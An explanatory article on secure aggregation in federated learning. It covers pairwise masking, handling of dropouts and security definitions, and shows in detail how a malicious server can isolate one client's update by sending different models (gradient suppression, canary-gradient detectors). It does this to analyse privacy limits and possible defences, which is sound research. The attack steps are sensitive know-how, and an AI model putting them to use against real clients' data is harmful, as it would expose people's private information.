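# Secure aggregation in federated learning when the server shapes what clients send

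## What does secure aggregation promise, and how does federated learning use it?

Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic protocols that let a server compute the sum of numbers held by many parties without seeing any one party's number. Its best-known use is in federated learning, which trains a machine-learning model on data that stays on the devices or inside the organisations that hold it. Each device or organisation (a *client*) uses its own data to compute a correction to a shared model. The *server* that runs the training needs only the sum of these corrections, so secure aggregation gives it that sum and hides the individual corrections. But the server also sends clients the model they correct, so their protection depends partly on which model it sends.

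### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind. What people type on their phones could improve text entry, but this data is private and there is a lot of it.

Training runs in rounds. At the start of each round, the server holds the current parameters θ of a neural network, the numbers that determine how the network behaves. It picks a *cohort* of available clients and sends θ to each. Each client trains the network on a random batch of its own data and returns an *update*. The server combines the updates into new parameters and begins the next round. *Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) gives typical figures from a survey of deployments: 100,000 to 10 million clients in total, 50 to 5,000 clients per cohort, and 500 to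 10,000 rounds.

What an update contains depends on the training algorithm, and Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, set out the two main ones. In federated stochastic gradient descent (FedSGD), client i computes one gradient gᵢ, a vector that records how the model's error on the batch would change if each parameter rose slightly. The server averages the gradients of the n clients and takes one step in the opposite direction:

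θ(new) = θ − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In federated averaging (FedAvg), each client takes k such steps by itself before it reports. It starts from θᵢ(0) = θ, draws a fresh batch at every step and computes

θᵢ(j+1) = θᵢ(j) − η · gᵢ(j), for j = 0, 1, …, k − 1

where gᵢ(j) is the gradient at θᵢ(j). It then sends back θᵢ(k), or the difference θᵢ(k) − θ, and the server averages what it receives. The extra local work saves communication: McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with synchronised gradient descent.

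Both algorithms use only the sum of the updates. This is still true when clients with more data get more weight. Client i, which holds a batch of mᵢ examples, submits mᵢ and mᵢ·gᵢ, and the server divides the sum of the mᵢ·gᵢ by the sum of the mᵢ.

### What a single update gives away

A client's update can reveal much about the raw data it was computed from. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word. The network receives the last word typed as a long vector with a 1 in that word's position and 0 everywhere else. In common architectures, each word then has at least one parameter whose gradient is non-zero only if the user typed that word. Anyone who sees the update can therefore use its non-zero entries to tell which words the user recently typed.

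For images and other data the general name is *gradient inversion*, the reconstruction of training data from a gradient or update. One method is a search. The attacker guesses an input x with label y, computes the gradient that the guess would have produced, and adjusts the guess to shrink the distance to the gradient g* that the client really sent:

minimise over x and y: distance( ∇L(x, y), g* )

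where L is the training loss. Another method needs no search. Suppose the network's first layer is fully connected (every neuron sees the whole input) and uses the common ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative values. If a neuron responds to an example x, the gradient of its weights is c·x and the gradient of its bias is c, for some number c. Dividing one by the other gives x exactly, as long as no other example in the batch set off the same neuron. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, push this further. They subtract each recovered example from the gradient, which leaves some other neuron with only one example, and repeat. A server that merely watched an honestly trained network recovered 94–100% of the photographs in ImageNet batches of up to 128, from one FedSGD round.

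Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, reach a much more reassuring result for the search method. For modern image classifiers and object detectors in realistic configurations, they judge reconstruction by an observing server improbable, even when the batch holds a single image. The two results are compatible because the cascade needs a fully connected first layer, which most image networks lack, and Valadi and colleagues leave aside closed-form attacks, attackers with learned knowledge of the clients' data, and servers that alter the model. The danger from an exposed update therefore varies a great deal with the architecture and the attacker, and organisations have to decide under that uncertainty. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model of readmission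 after heart failure. The project went no further after the national privacy authority concluded that the model weights might expose patient information. Much of this uncertainty goes away if the server never sees an individual client's update.

### Masks that cancel

Bonawitz and colleagues hide the updates with *pairwise masks*. Every pair of clients agrees on a random number that the server does not know. One client adds it to its input and the other subtracts it, so the mask cancels out in the total. All arithmetic is modulo a fixed number R, so values wrap round to 0 on reaching R.

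Suppose three clients have inputs 5, 2 and 9, and R is 100. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask s₁₂ = 40, clients 1 and 3 share s₁₃ = 17, and clients 2 and 3 share s₂₃ = 61. In each pair, the lower-numbered client adds the mask to its input and the other client subtracts it.

| Client | Input | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | + 40 + 17 | 62 |
| 2 | 2 | − 40 + 61 | 23 |
| 3 | 9 | − 17 − 61 | −69, which is 31 modulo 100 |

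The server adds 62, 23 and 31, gets 116, and keeps 16, which is 5 + 2 + 9. It can't infer anything more from the individual values, because inputs of 10, 3 and 3 with masks of 40, 12 and 60 would have produced the same three messages. Any other inputs that sum to 16 could also have produced them, with suitable masks.

Real updates are vectors with up to millions of entries, and exchanging a random mask of that length for every pair of clients would take too much bandwidth. So each pair agrees only on a short *seed*, which both clients expand into the full mask with a pseudorandom generator, a function whose output looks random to anyone without the seed. They agree on the seed using Diffie–Hellman key agreement. Each client publishes a public key, then combines its own secret key with the other's public key to compute the same value. The server relays the public keys but cannot compute that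 value.

### Dropouts and late messages

Phones often lose their connection. If client 3 disappears after the masks are in place, the server holds 62 + 23 = 85, which still contains client 3's masks, 17 + 61 = 78. The server needs to obtain that 78 and subtract it to get the true partial sum of 7.

The protocol prepares for dropouts with Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret into n shares so that any t of them can rebuild it but any t − 1 reveal nothing about it. Before sending its input, each client distributes shares of its mask key to the other clients. When client 3 drops out, the remaining clients send their shares of its key to the server, which recomputes the masks 17 and 61.

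This repair opens a hole of its own. Client 3 may only have been slow. If its 31 arrives after the server has recovered the masks, the server computes 31 + 78 = 109 and reads off the input, 9. A malicious server could get the same result by falsely reporting client 3 as lost. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore add a *self-mask*: each client draws a second seed bᵢ, adds its expansion too, and distributes shares of bᵢ as well. With G for the pseudorandom generator, client i sends

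yᵢ = xᵢ + G(bᵢ) + [sum of G(sᵢⱼ) over all j > i] − [sum of G(sᵢⱼ) over all j < i] (mod R)

where sᵢⱼ is now the seed that clients i and j share. For any given peer, an honest client will release a share of the self-mask seed or a share of the mask key, never both. If client 3's self-mask is 55, its late message is 86. The server can strip the pairwise masks and obtain 64, but 64 is 9 + 55, and the 55 stays secret.

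In the version for malicious servers the steps run as follows.

1. Each client signs and sends two public keys, one for masks and one for encrypting messages to its peers. The server forwards them.
2. Each client draws its self-mask seed, splits the seed and its mask key into shares, encrypts every share for its recipient and sends them through the server.
3. Each client sends its masked input yᵢ.
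4. The server announces whose inputs arrived. Each client signs this list, and the server passes the signatures round.
5. Each client checks that at least t peers signed the same list. It then releases self-mask shares for the clients on the list and key shares for those who dropped out. The server rebuilds the masks and subtracts them.

If fewer than t clients remain at any step, the run aborts and the server learns no sum. Step 4 is needed only against a malicious server, which could otherwise show different lists to different clients and collect more secrets than it should.

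The threshold t must be high enough to make that trick fail. Honest clients sign only one list, but clients that collude with the server may sign two. With n clients, c of them colluding, two conflicting lists can receive at most n + c signatures in total. They therefore cannot both reach t if 2t > n + c, which is the condition in Bonawitz and colleagues' theorem. For 1,000 clients and no collusion, t = 501 is enough. To withstand 333 colluding clients, t must be at least 667, and the sum then includes at least 334 honest inputs.

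Secure aggregation adds a modest amount of bandwidth. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit entries, a client sends and receives 1.73 times as much data as it would by uploading its vector unmasked. Dropouts are a bigger problem because they slow the server. With 1,000 clients and 100,000 entries, the server in Bonawitz and colleagues' prototype needed about five seconds of computing when every client stayed and nearly seven minutes when 30% left, because it had to remove the mask that each lost client shared with every remaining client.

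### Fewer neighbours, fewer messages

Masks need not link every pair of clients. In *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues (2020) link each client to a small set of neighbours, whose number grows only logarithmically with the size of the cohort. They calculate that with 10,000 clients, each needs to communicate with only 3% of the others to ensure that its input is summed with at least 5,000 others, even if 5% of clients are corrupt and 5% drop out. With fewer links, however, a malicious server can split the cohort and learn the sum of each part separately, as Ma and colleagues point out. With 5,000 clients, a fifth of them corrupt and a fifth dropping out, it can obtain two partial sums instead of the single total it is supposed to learn.

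In all these protocols, clients have to wait for each other. If suitable phones check in at ten per second, a cohort of 10,000 takes over a quarter of an hour to assemble, and by then some of the first to arrive have dropped out. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, say that the need for clients to stay online has limited Google's use of the technique. Newer *one-shot* protocols need only one message from each client.

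One of them, *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024), uses two layers of encryption. Each client encrypts its input xᵢ under a fresh key kᵢ, with a scheme in which adding ciphertexts adds both the inputs and the keys. It then encrypts the short key kᵢ under the public key of a small committee. The server adds up each kind of ciphertext to get the encrypted sum of inputs and the encrypted sum of keys. The committee decrypts only the sum of keys, which is enough to decrypt the sum of inputs. The committee's work does not grow with the length of the update, and privacy holds as long as a majority of the committee is honest.

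Adding keys together makes an attack possible. A colluding client that sees the encrypted keys of earlier clients can submit minus their sum as its own. The earlier keys then cancel, leaving only the next client's key, which exposes that client's input. Willow prevents this by requiring a *zero-knowledge proof* that the client knows its own key, which reveals nothing else about the key. Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026), in *WillowFold*, found a gap in the security argument, which works only if the proofs have a stronger property, roughly that seeing other people's proofs does not help anyone forge a new one. They supply such proofs and also cut the committee's checking work from linear to logarithmic in the number of clients.

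To protect against a malicious server, Willow adds verifiers who check that no contribution enters the sum twice. They do not check who the contributors are, so the server can add *Sybil clients*, fake participants under its control, to a cohort. Bell-Clark and colleagues propose adding noise to mitigate this. In *TACITA*, Madathil, Lazzaretti and colleagues (2025) consider that too weak. They criticise Willow and OPA, another one-shot protocol, for letting the server manipulate the aggregation. In their own protocol, clients sign their inputs under registered keys, which requires the kind of identity system Willow was designed to avoid. According to *DisAgg* (2026), OPA also relies on a committee of helper clients, and its overhead rises with the sizes of both the model and the committee.

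### What "secure" means

Cryptographers define security for all these protocols by comparing them with an *ideal functionality*, an imagined trusted party that does the job perfectly. For secure aggregation, this party collects the inputs x₁, …, xₙ in private, gives the server x₁ + … + xₙ, and reveals nothing else. Real networks require a weaker ideal. In Bell-Clark and colleagues' version, a malicious server may leave out honest clients of its choice, and an adversary may choose the inputs of the clients it controls. The adversary may also abort the run, but only before it sees the result. In Bonawitz and colleagues' version, the trusted party also refuses to reveal any sum that covers fewer than t − c honest clients.

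A protocol is secure if whatever an attacker sees in the real run, it could have made up from what the trusted party would have given it. To prove this, one constructs a *simulator*, an algorithm that receives only the permitted output and the attacker's own inputs and must produce a fake transcript that no efficient test can tell from a real one. In the three-client example, a simulator that knows only the total, 16, can draw 62 and 23 at random and set the last value to 31 so that the sum comes out right. Real messages have exactly the same distribution, so they cannot have carried any extra information. (The full protocol replaces truly random masks with pseudorandom ones, hence the restriction to efficient tests.)

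The proof has to cover either a *semi-honest* server, which follows the protocol but studies everything it receives, or a *malicious* one, which may send any messages it likes. Bonawitz and colleagues prove security against a semi-honest server colluding with fewer than t clients. Security against a malicious server requires the signatures, the extra checking step and the stricter bound on t. The proof also needs an idealised hash function, because a malicious server can choose which clients to declare lost after receiving the masked inputs, when the simulator can no longer change the fake inputs it has supplied.

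The guarantee does not cover anything the server can infer from the sum. If client 3 tells the server its input of 9, the server can work out that the other two total 7. In the keyboard case, the server may learn that somebody in the cohort typed a certain word, though not who. The guarantee also does not cover correctness, so a corrupt client can spoil the total by submitting absurd values.

### The assumptions underneath

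Security against a malicious server depends on the clients knowing whom they share masks with. Bonawitz and colleagues assume a public key infrastructure, a directory in which each client registers a signing key and nobody can register in another's name. Without this directory, the server could impersonate every other client to one victim, collect all the victim's shares and unmask its input. The alternative is to trust the server to forward the first round of keys honestly. Willow needs a directory only for its committee and verifiers, but this leaves it exposed to the Sybil problem.

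A directory does not stop registered clients from colluding, so the proofs also assume a limit on how many do. In Bonawitz and colleagues' main setting, the limit is under a third of the cohort. Willow's formal guarantee holds for any number of corrupt clients, but it limits the number of corrupt committee members instead. Even under Willow, a client has no privacy if everyone else in its cohort is corrupt, because they can subtract their own inputs from the sum to get the client's input.

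The remaining assumption, which is easy to miss in the wording of the theorems, is that the adversary has no influence over the honest clients' inputs. The theorems hold for every choice of those inputs, but they treat them as given from outside the protocol. Pasquini and colleagues stress that this is so in the malicious model as well as the semi-honest one. A malicious server may corrupt any message of the aggregation protocol, but it is assumed to have no influence over the number 5 that client 1 brings to it. In federated learning, that number is the result of training that began with the server's own parameters, so the server can influence it.

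## Why does the promise weaken when the server supplies the model?

To see how much influence the server has over the clients' inputs, write U for the training procedure, Dᵢ for client i's data and θᵢ for the parameters that the server sends to client i. The client's input to secure aggregation is then

xᵢ = U(θᵢ, Dᵢ)

In an honest round every θᵢ is the same, but nothing in the aggregation protocol enforces this. With a perfectly secure protocol, the server therefore learns

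U(θ₁, D₁) + U(θ₂, D₂) + … + U(θₙ, Dₙ)

for parameters θ₁, …, θₙ of its own choice. It also gets a new sum in every round, so it can study one answer before choosing the next parameters. It only ever sees sums, but it has a large say in what goes into them.

### A model with one parameter

A model with one parameter, θ, is enough to show the problem. It predicts y from x as ReLU(θx), which is θx when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient with respect to θ is (θx − y)·x when θx is positive and 0 otherwise. Three clients each hold one example.

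| Client | Example (x, y) | Gradient at θ = 1 | Gradient at θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3) | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | (4, 2) | 8 | 0 |

If the server sends θ = 1 to everyone, it receives −2 + 2 + 8 = 8, a sum that many other combinations of gradients could have produced. If it sends θ = 1 to client 1 and θ = −1 to the other two, it receives −2 + 0 + 0 = −2, which is client 1's gradient. The other two gradients are zero because θ = −1 switches the model off for any positive x. The server learns client 1's gradient even though the masks worked as designed and clients 2 and 3 followed their instructions.

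A second round lets the server recover client 1's data. Client 1's gradient is θx² − xy, and the server already knows that x² − xy = −2. It now sends θ = 2 to client 1 and θ = −1 to the others, and learns that 2x² − xy = −1. Subtracting gives x² = 1. A negative x would have produced no gradient, so x = 1 and y = 3. This works as long as client 1 uses the same example in both rounds.

Federated averaging, in which clients return new parameters instead of gradients, does not prevent this. With one local step and a learning rate of 0.1, client 1's parameter moves from 1 to 1.2, while the other two stay at −1. The server receives the sum, −0.8, and subtracts the two −1s it sent out, which leaves client 1's 1.2. A minimum cohort size does not help either, because the sum contains the required three inputs even though only one depends on a client's data.

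If the server had to send the same positive θ to everyone, it would always receive 21θ − 13 from these clients. However many values of θ it tried, it would learn only two totals, the sums of x² and xy. But real networks have far more parameters to manipulate, and some attacks on them work even when every client gets the same model.

### Why no theorem is false

In the attack above, the permitted output is −2. A simulator given only this number can produce convincing fakes of the masked messages, so the real messages revealed nothing beyond the sum, as the theorem guarantees.

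Pasquini and colleagues make the point by attacking the ideal functionality, in which a trusted party adds up the clients' inputs. That party would give the server the same −2. They stress that the theorems of Bonawitz, Bell and their colleagues cover only the aggregation protocol, not the federated learning system that uses it.

When the server supplies the model, federated learning leaks even if a trusted adder sums the clients' updates, so a composition theorem does not help. Composition theorems let cryptographers replace an ideal functionality inside a larger system with a real protocol. Such a theorem could show only that federated learning with masks is as private as federated learning with a trusted adder.

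A flaw in the protocol itself is a different problem from the server's control over the model. Zhang, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Attacks and Defenses in Secure Aggregation for Federated Deep Learning*, criticise MicroSecAgg, a protocol that saves communication by letting each client keep one mask r for all rounds. Anyone who obtained two masked updates, x + r and x′ + r, could subtract one from the other and see how the client's update had changed, though obtaining them is not easy because MicroSecAgg sends these values only as exponents. Using a fresh mask for every round removes this weakness, but no choice of masks would stop the attack on the one-parameter model. The formal definition in the paper covers many rounds, but each client simply "holds an input" at the start of each one, so even a multi-round definition can miss the server's influence on that input.

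Researchers who study gradient inversion have often assumed that the attacker lacks this influence. In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) do not allow their attacker to change the architecture or send parameters that do not represent the model being learned. They write that the attack would be "near-trivial" without these limits.

### What the server controls

The server can set more than the parameters. In the standard protocol, as Pasquini and colleagues describe it, the server also fixes the architecture and the learning rate, samples the clients for each round, and continues until the parameters converge. The loss function usually comes with the rest of the training program. A deployment can remove some of these choices from the server's control before training starts.

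| Setting | How a dishonest server can use it | Can a deployment fix it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | To shape each client's update directly | Only the starting values |
| Architecture | To add layers that expose data or are easy to switch off | Yes, in the client software |
| Loss function | To choose which errors the gradient records | Yes, in the client software |
| Learning rate, batch size, local steps | To control how far local training changes the model and how many examples share an update | Yes, as values or permitted ranges |
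| Cohort | To surround a target with clients it controls | Partly, with a client register and a minimum size |
| Number of rounds | To question the same client repeatedly | Yes, with a limit per client |

The server can support an attack with settings that would not look odd to a client. Pasquini and colleagues describe an attack that plants a detector for a chosen image in the model. Several steps of local training might overwrite the detector, so the server picks a low learning rate, which it can send to all clients. It can also choose an architecture without a bias term in the last layer, because that term's gradient is the one their method cannot suppress.

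An independent register of clients makes it harder for the server to add Sybil clients to the cohort. Gilbert (2022) rejects this remedy in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* because the server might bribe or impersonate whoever keeps the register.

The parameters are the hardest part to fix in advance, because after the first round they depend on sums that nobody knows beforehand. A deployment can fix the rule that turns each sum into new parameters, but a client can check that the server followed the rule only if it knows the previous parameters and the sum. In some variants of federated learning, clients receive the sum and compute the new parameters themselves. The original design leaves this step to the server because that scales better. A phone that first joins in round 900 also lacks the sums and parameters from earlier rounds.

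### What an honest sum gives away

Even when the server sends everyone the correct model, the sum still depends on each client's data, and secure aggregation does not limit how much the sum reveals. Checking the model does not solve this problem, which also arises outside neural networks. In *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026), several institutions jointly look for patterns in donors' immune cells. Secure aggregation hides each institution's contribution, and the study separately tests whether the released patterns reveal that a particular donor took part.

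Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, measure the leak as mutual information, the average amount by which seeing the sum reduces uncertainty about one client's update. For one round of FedSGD, their main bound is

leakage ≤ C·d* / ((N − 1)·B) + (d*/2) · log(N / (N − 1))

Here N is the number of clients, B is the batch size and C is a constant that depends on the gradients. The rank of the gradients' covariance matrix, d*, is roughly the number of independent directions in which gradients vary, and it can be much smaller than the number of parameters. Both terms in the bound shrink roughly as 1/N. The bound for T rounds is T times as large.

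The bound assumes that the server and clients follow the protocol, that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, and that the gradients are statistically well behaved. The justification for the last assumption relies on models of training that exclude networks with ReLU activations, which are very common.

Their experiments do include such networks. They divided two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs), among 50 simulated clients and estimated the leak with a neural network. With more than 20 clients in a round and batches of 32, the sum revealed less than 2% of the information in a client's MNIST batch and less than 5% for CIFAR10. One picture is about 3% of a batch of 32, so a leak of just under 5% could still, in principle, include a whole photograph.

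The bound can fail when the server is dishonest. Elkordy and colleagues treat a client that drops out as one that sends a fixed update of zero, and they leave it out of N. In the one-parameter attack, the server makes two of the three clients send that same update. N therefore falls to 1, the formula divides by zero, and the bound no longer sets a limit.

An average can also hide a serious leak for one person. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr, 2024) examines when the sum alone provides differential privacy, a worst-case guarantee that changing one record hardly changes the probability of any output. If three of four clients have only zeros in the last quarter of their update vectors, the server sees that part of the fourth client's update exactly. The same happens with the keyboard model if only one person in the cohort typed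 a certain word. The sum prevents this only if the other clients' updates vary in every direction in which the one client's update can. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this condition almost never holds for large neural networks, so clients need to add noise.

In *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) measure the worst case. The server follows the protocol, observes a single round, and must decide from the sum which of two candidate updates one client sent. They tested two single-layer networks, with 60, 70 or 90 of 100 clients taking part in each round. One network had 210 parameters and was trained on a table of personal records, and the other had 7,850 and was trained on handwritten digits. For the smaller network, the server could keep its rates of wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting the first candidate both down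 to 0.5%. Its error rates were even lower for the larger network. Increasing the number of clients from 60 to 90 made little difference.

Their explanation treats the other clients' updates as noise. When there are many clients, this noise is approximately Gaussian, and a quantity Δ measures how far apart the two candidates are relative to it. If each update has d entries of limited average size and n other clients take part, then for the worst pair of updates

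Δ ≥ 2·√(d / n)

Δ falls to 1 only if the cohort has at least 4d other clients, which is four million for a model with a million parameters. Even then, the server would guess correctly about 69% of the time. In practice, cohorts have at most a few thousand clients.

This test favours the attacker. The server already has the two candidates, the experimenters chose a pair that is especially easy to tell apart, and the server can simulate training to learn what typical updates look like. A server that passes the test cannot necessarily reconstruct anyone's data. The result is also compatible with that of Elkordy and colleagues, because choosing between two candidates takes only one bit, a tiny fraction of the information in a batch of pictures. Ngo and colleagues' result is the more relevant of the two for organisations that need to hide whether a person's record was used.

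Sums from an honest server reveal more when the cohort changes from round to round. Suppose the server keeps θ = 1 in the one-parameter example but sums two clients at a time. The sum is 0 for clients 1 and 2, 6 for clients 1 and 3, and 10 for clients 2 and 3. Solving these three equations gives the clients' individual values, −2, 2 and 8. In real training the model changes every round, so the equations hold only approximately. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, therefore solve for a few features that indicate a property of interest, such as whether a client's data includes a certain record. Their server follows the protocol throughout, so clients cannot detect the attack. However, the attack requires the same clients to take part repeatedly, and in the largest deployments a phone will probably take part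 only once.

### Is the combination unsound?

Pasquini and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation "has been incorrectly combined with federated learning" and gives users a false sense of security. They say people expect it to blur the details of each update by mixing many together, and to make whatever does leak impossible to trace to one person. A server that suppresses the updates of all clients but one removes both protections.

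The usual reply is that secure aggregation was meant only as one layer of protection. Elkordy and colleagues call it a "supporting protocol" for methods such as differential privacy, which need less noise when the server sees only a sum. Pasquini and colleagues themselves describe Bonawitz and colleagues' proposal as a first step. This describes the intention fairly, but it answers the criticism only where another layer provides the protection that secure aggregation lacks. Noise that the server adds after aggregation does not provide it, since a malicious server can leave the noise out.

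The criticism is strongest for protocols that claim security against a malicious server. Bonawitz and colleagues' extra safeguards protect against a server that lies about who dropped out. Such a server would presumably also send two different models, so the safeguards achieve little unless something else constrains the model.

Secure aggregation still makes a practical difference, and Pasquini and colleagues go too far if they claim otherwise. Without it, a server can collect every client's update in every round just by keeping what it receives. Secure aggregation forces the server to tamper with the models, and the simplest attack Pasquini and colleagues describe exposes one client per round. Kerkouche and colleagues consider active attacks less practical than passive ones because there are ways to detect or prevent them, but someone has to check for them. Current clients train whatever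 model arrives, a weakness Pasquini and colleagues compare to software that fails to validate its input. They also describe attacks that leave much fainter traces.

Gilbert proposes replacing secure aggregation altogether. Each client would add noise to its own update, and would add more when more clients take part, because the noise partly averages out in the combined model. This is simpler and does not rely on the server being honest about who is in the cohort. But the evidence for it is that known reconstruction attacks fail, which is weaker than a proof. It also gives up the advantage that makes secure aggregation useful as a layer, which is that each client can add only a share of the noise needed.

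### What a joint definition would have to say

A definition of security for the whole system would have to start from the clients' data. Its trusted party would receive the data D₁, …, Dₙ instead of finished updates, and the definition would state exactly what the server may request from that party.

The most permissive definition lets the server choose separate parameters for each client and returns the sum of the resulting updates. Existing protocols meet this definition, but it allows the attack on the one-parameter model. A stricter definition accepts only one set of parameters per round and uses it for every client. This rules out that attack but still lets the server choose any parameters. An even stricter definition could have the trusted party start from an agreed model and apply an agreed rule after every round, which would leave the server no choice of parameters. The server would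 still learn whatever the sums of honestly computed updates reveal.

To limit that as well, the definition needs a bound on the output. Let V(D) be everything the server sees over the whole of training when the clients' data is D, and let D′ differ from D in one client's data. For every strategy by which the server might choose its questions, including strategies that depend on earlier answers, and for every set S of possible views, the definition could require

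Pr[V(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[V(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This is differential privacy for a client's whole dataset, where the small numbers ε and δ limit how much can leak. *Private Federated Statistics in an Interactive Setting* (2022) takes a related approach to statistical queries. Each client randomises its own answer, and a protocol reveals only the sum of the answers. The client's own randomness gives it a guarantee that does not depend on anyone else, and the summing gives it a stronger one that depends on how many others take part. A definition for federated learning would have to state how many of the other clients must be honest, because clients under the server's control can leave out their noise.

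## How can a server isolate one client by sending out different models?

In the one-parameter example, the server silenced two clients by sending them θ = −1, which worked only because their values of x were positive. In practice, the server has to silence clients whose data it has never seen, using a network with millions of parameters. Pasquini and colleagues found that setting a few well-chosen parameters to zero is enough. They use the term *model inconsistency* for sending different parameters to different clients in one round, and they built two attacks that rely on it. Gradient suppression reveals a client's whole update. The canary-gradient attack reveals only whether the client's data has a particular property, but it is much harder to notice.

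### Switching off a network

A typical layer of a neural network multiplies its input x by weights W, adds a bias b and applies the ReLU function:

output = ReLU(W·x + b)

As in the one-parameter model, the gradient for W and b is zero whenever W·x + b is negative, and training software also sets it to zero when W·x + b is exactly 0. Layers sometimes get stuck in this state by accident, which engineers call the dying-ReLU problem. A server can cause it on purpose by setting every weight to 0 and every bias to 0 or less. The layer then stays inactive for any input and any loss function.

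In a plain stack of ReLU layers, the server needs to zero only the first layer's weights, as long as no later layer has a positive bias. The first layer outputs zeros, the second adds a non-positive bias and also outputs zeros, and so on through the stack. The last layer usually has no ReLU, so its bias still gets a gradient. That bias is a tiny share of the parameters, and Pasquini and colleagues found that they could ignore its gradient when reconstructing images.

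Many modern networks put a normalisation layer between the weights and the ReLU. This layer rescales its input to a standard range, giving x̂, and then computes γ·x̂ + β, where γ and β are learned parameters. If the server sets both to 0, the ReLU receives only zeros whatever the weights are, so the server doesn't need to change the weights.

In a network without ReLU, the server has to change the last two layers. It sets the last layer's weights to 0, so the earlier layers don't affect the output and their parameters get no gradient. The last layer's weights would still get a gradient proportional to their inputs, so the server makes those inputs zero too. It does this by giving the second-to-last layer zero weights and a bias at which its activation function outputs 0. A sigmoid never quite reaches 0, but a large negative bias brings it close enough.

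### Recovering the target's update

In gradient suppression, the server picks a target client, either at random or by something it can see, such as an IP address. It sends the target the honest parameters θ and every other client the silenced parameters θ̃. Under FedSGD, the other clients submit zero vectors, so the sum is the target's gradient.

Under FedAvg, a silenced client takes k local steps, but each step subtracts a gradient of zero, so it returns θ̃ unchanged. With n clients, the server receives

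(n − 1)·θ̃ + θ(target, k)

where θ(target, k) is the target's model after its k steps. The server knows n and θ̃, so it can subtract the first term exactly. It then subtracts θ from what is left to see how the target's data changed the model.

The attack works with any number of clients, because the clients not being targeted contribute either nothing or something the server can calculate. The server needs no colluding clients and no knowledge of anyone's data. Reading the updates of all n clients takes n rounds, but the server can alternate these with honest rounds so that the model keeps improving.

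The server now has the target's update but still has to extract data from it. Valadi and colleagues found that this can be hard for a server that only observes an honestly trained image network. A malicious server can make it easier by also sending the target a crafted model. Gradient suppression therefore leaves the target as exposed to a tampering server as it would be without secure aggregation.

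The silenced clients can easily notice the attack, because their gradients are zero from the first step, which almost never happens in honest training. The target receives a normal model and sees nothing wrong. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that clients with a zero gradient should refuse to take part in the aggregation. Too few clients would then remain, and the protocol would abort before it revealed the target's update. The target's privacy would therefore depend on other clients' checks.

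The server can avoid this check if it accepts a less exact result. It sends a well-trained model to the other clients and an untrained one to the target. Well-trained models produce small gradients, so the target's gradient should dominate the sum, and no client produces a gradient of zero. Pasquini and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not measure how much noise remains.

Encrypting the model does not stop the attack either. Some systems use fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted numbers, so that the server never sees the parameters. The server can still multiply the encrypted parameters by 0 before it sends them to every client except the target. It then needs one colluding client to learn the decrypted sum.

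### Asking one question with two parameters

In the canary-gradient attack, the server sends the other clients models in which a few parameters, ξ, get zero gradient and the rest work normally. It sends the target a version in which ξ gets a nonzero gradient only if the target's batch contains what the server is looking for. Most entries in the sum combine all clients' updates, but the entries for ξ come from the target alone. If they are not zero, the server knows that the target's batch contains what it was looking for.

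Suppose the server wants to know whether the target has a certain photograph. It trains the part of the network before ξ so that the value entering the ReLU is positive for this photograph and negative for other images. The other images used in training come from a *shadow dataset*, a collection of the same general kind as the client's data. The photograph then activates the ReLU and gives ξ a nonzero gradient, while other images should not.

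Pasquini and colleagues tested this on ResNet20, a small image classifier, using only two parameters, one γ and one β in the last normalisation layer, or about 0.0007% of the network. They first replaced the network's batch normalisation with layer normalisation, because with batch normalisation clients also report running averages, which would reveal the answer.

The private and shadow images came from different collections, chosen from CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, which gave six pairings. For each pairing, the experimenters chose 50 target photographs at random, trained a detector for each, and tested it on batches with and without that photograph. The detectors never missed their target photographs but sometimes reacted to similar images, more often in larger batches. Accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images and above 96% in the worst setting. Under FedAvg, with batches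 of 64 and a common learning rate of 0.001, accuracy was still around 97% after the largest number of local steps they tried.

These figures are less impressive for a search across many clients. Half of the test cases contained the photograph, so if the detector never misses, 99% accuracy means false alarms in about 2% of the cases without it. If the server tests 1,000 clients and one has the photograph, it can expect one correct alarm and about 20 false ones, though even from a false alarm it learns that the client has a similar image. A negative result applies only to the batch used in that round, since the photograph may be elsewhere in the client's data. The attack is therefore best suited to checking a suspicion about a particular client.

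The server must already have the photograph, or examples of whatever else it wants to detect. With suitable examples, it could look for a general category, such as pictures of red cars. It can also plant several detectors in one model or test several clients in one round, using different parameters for each.

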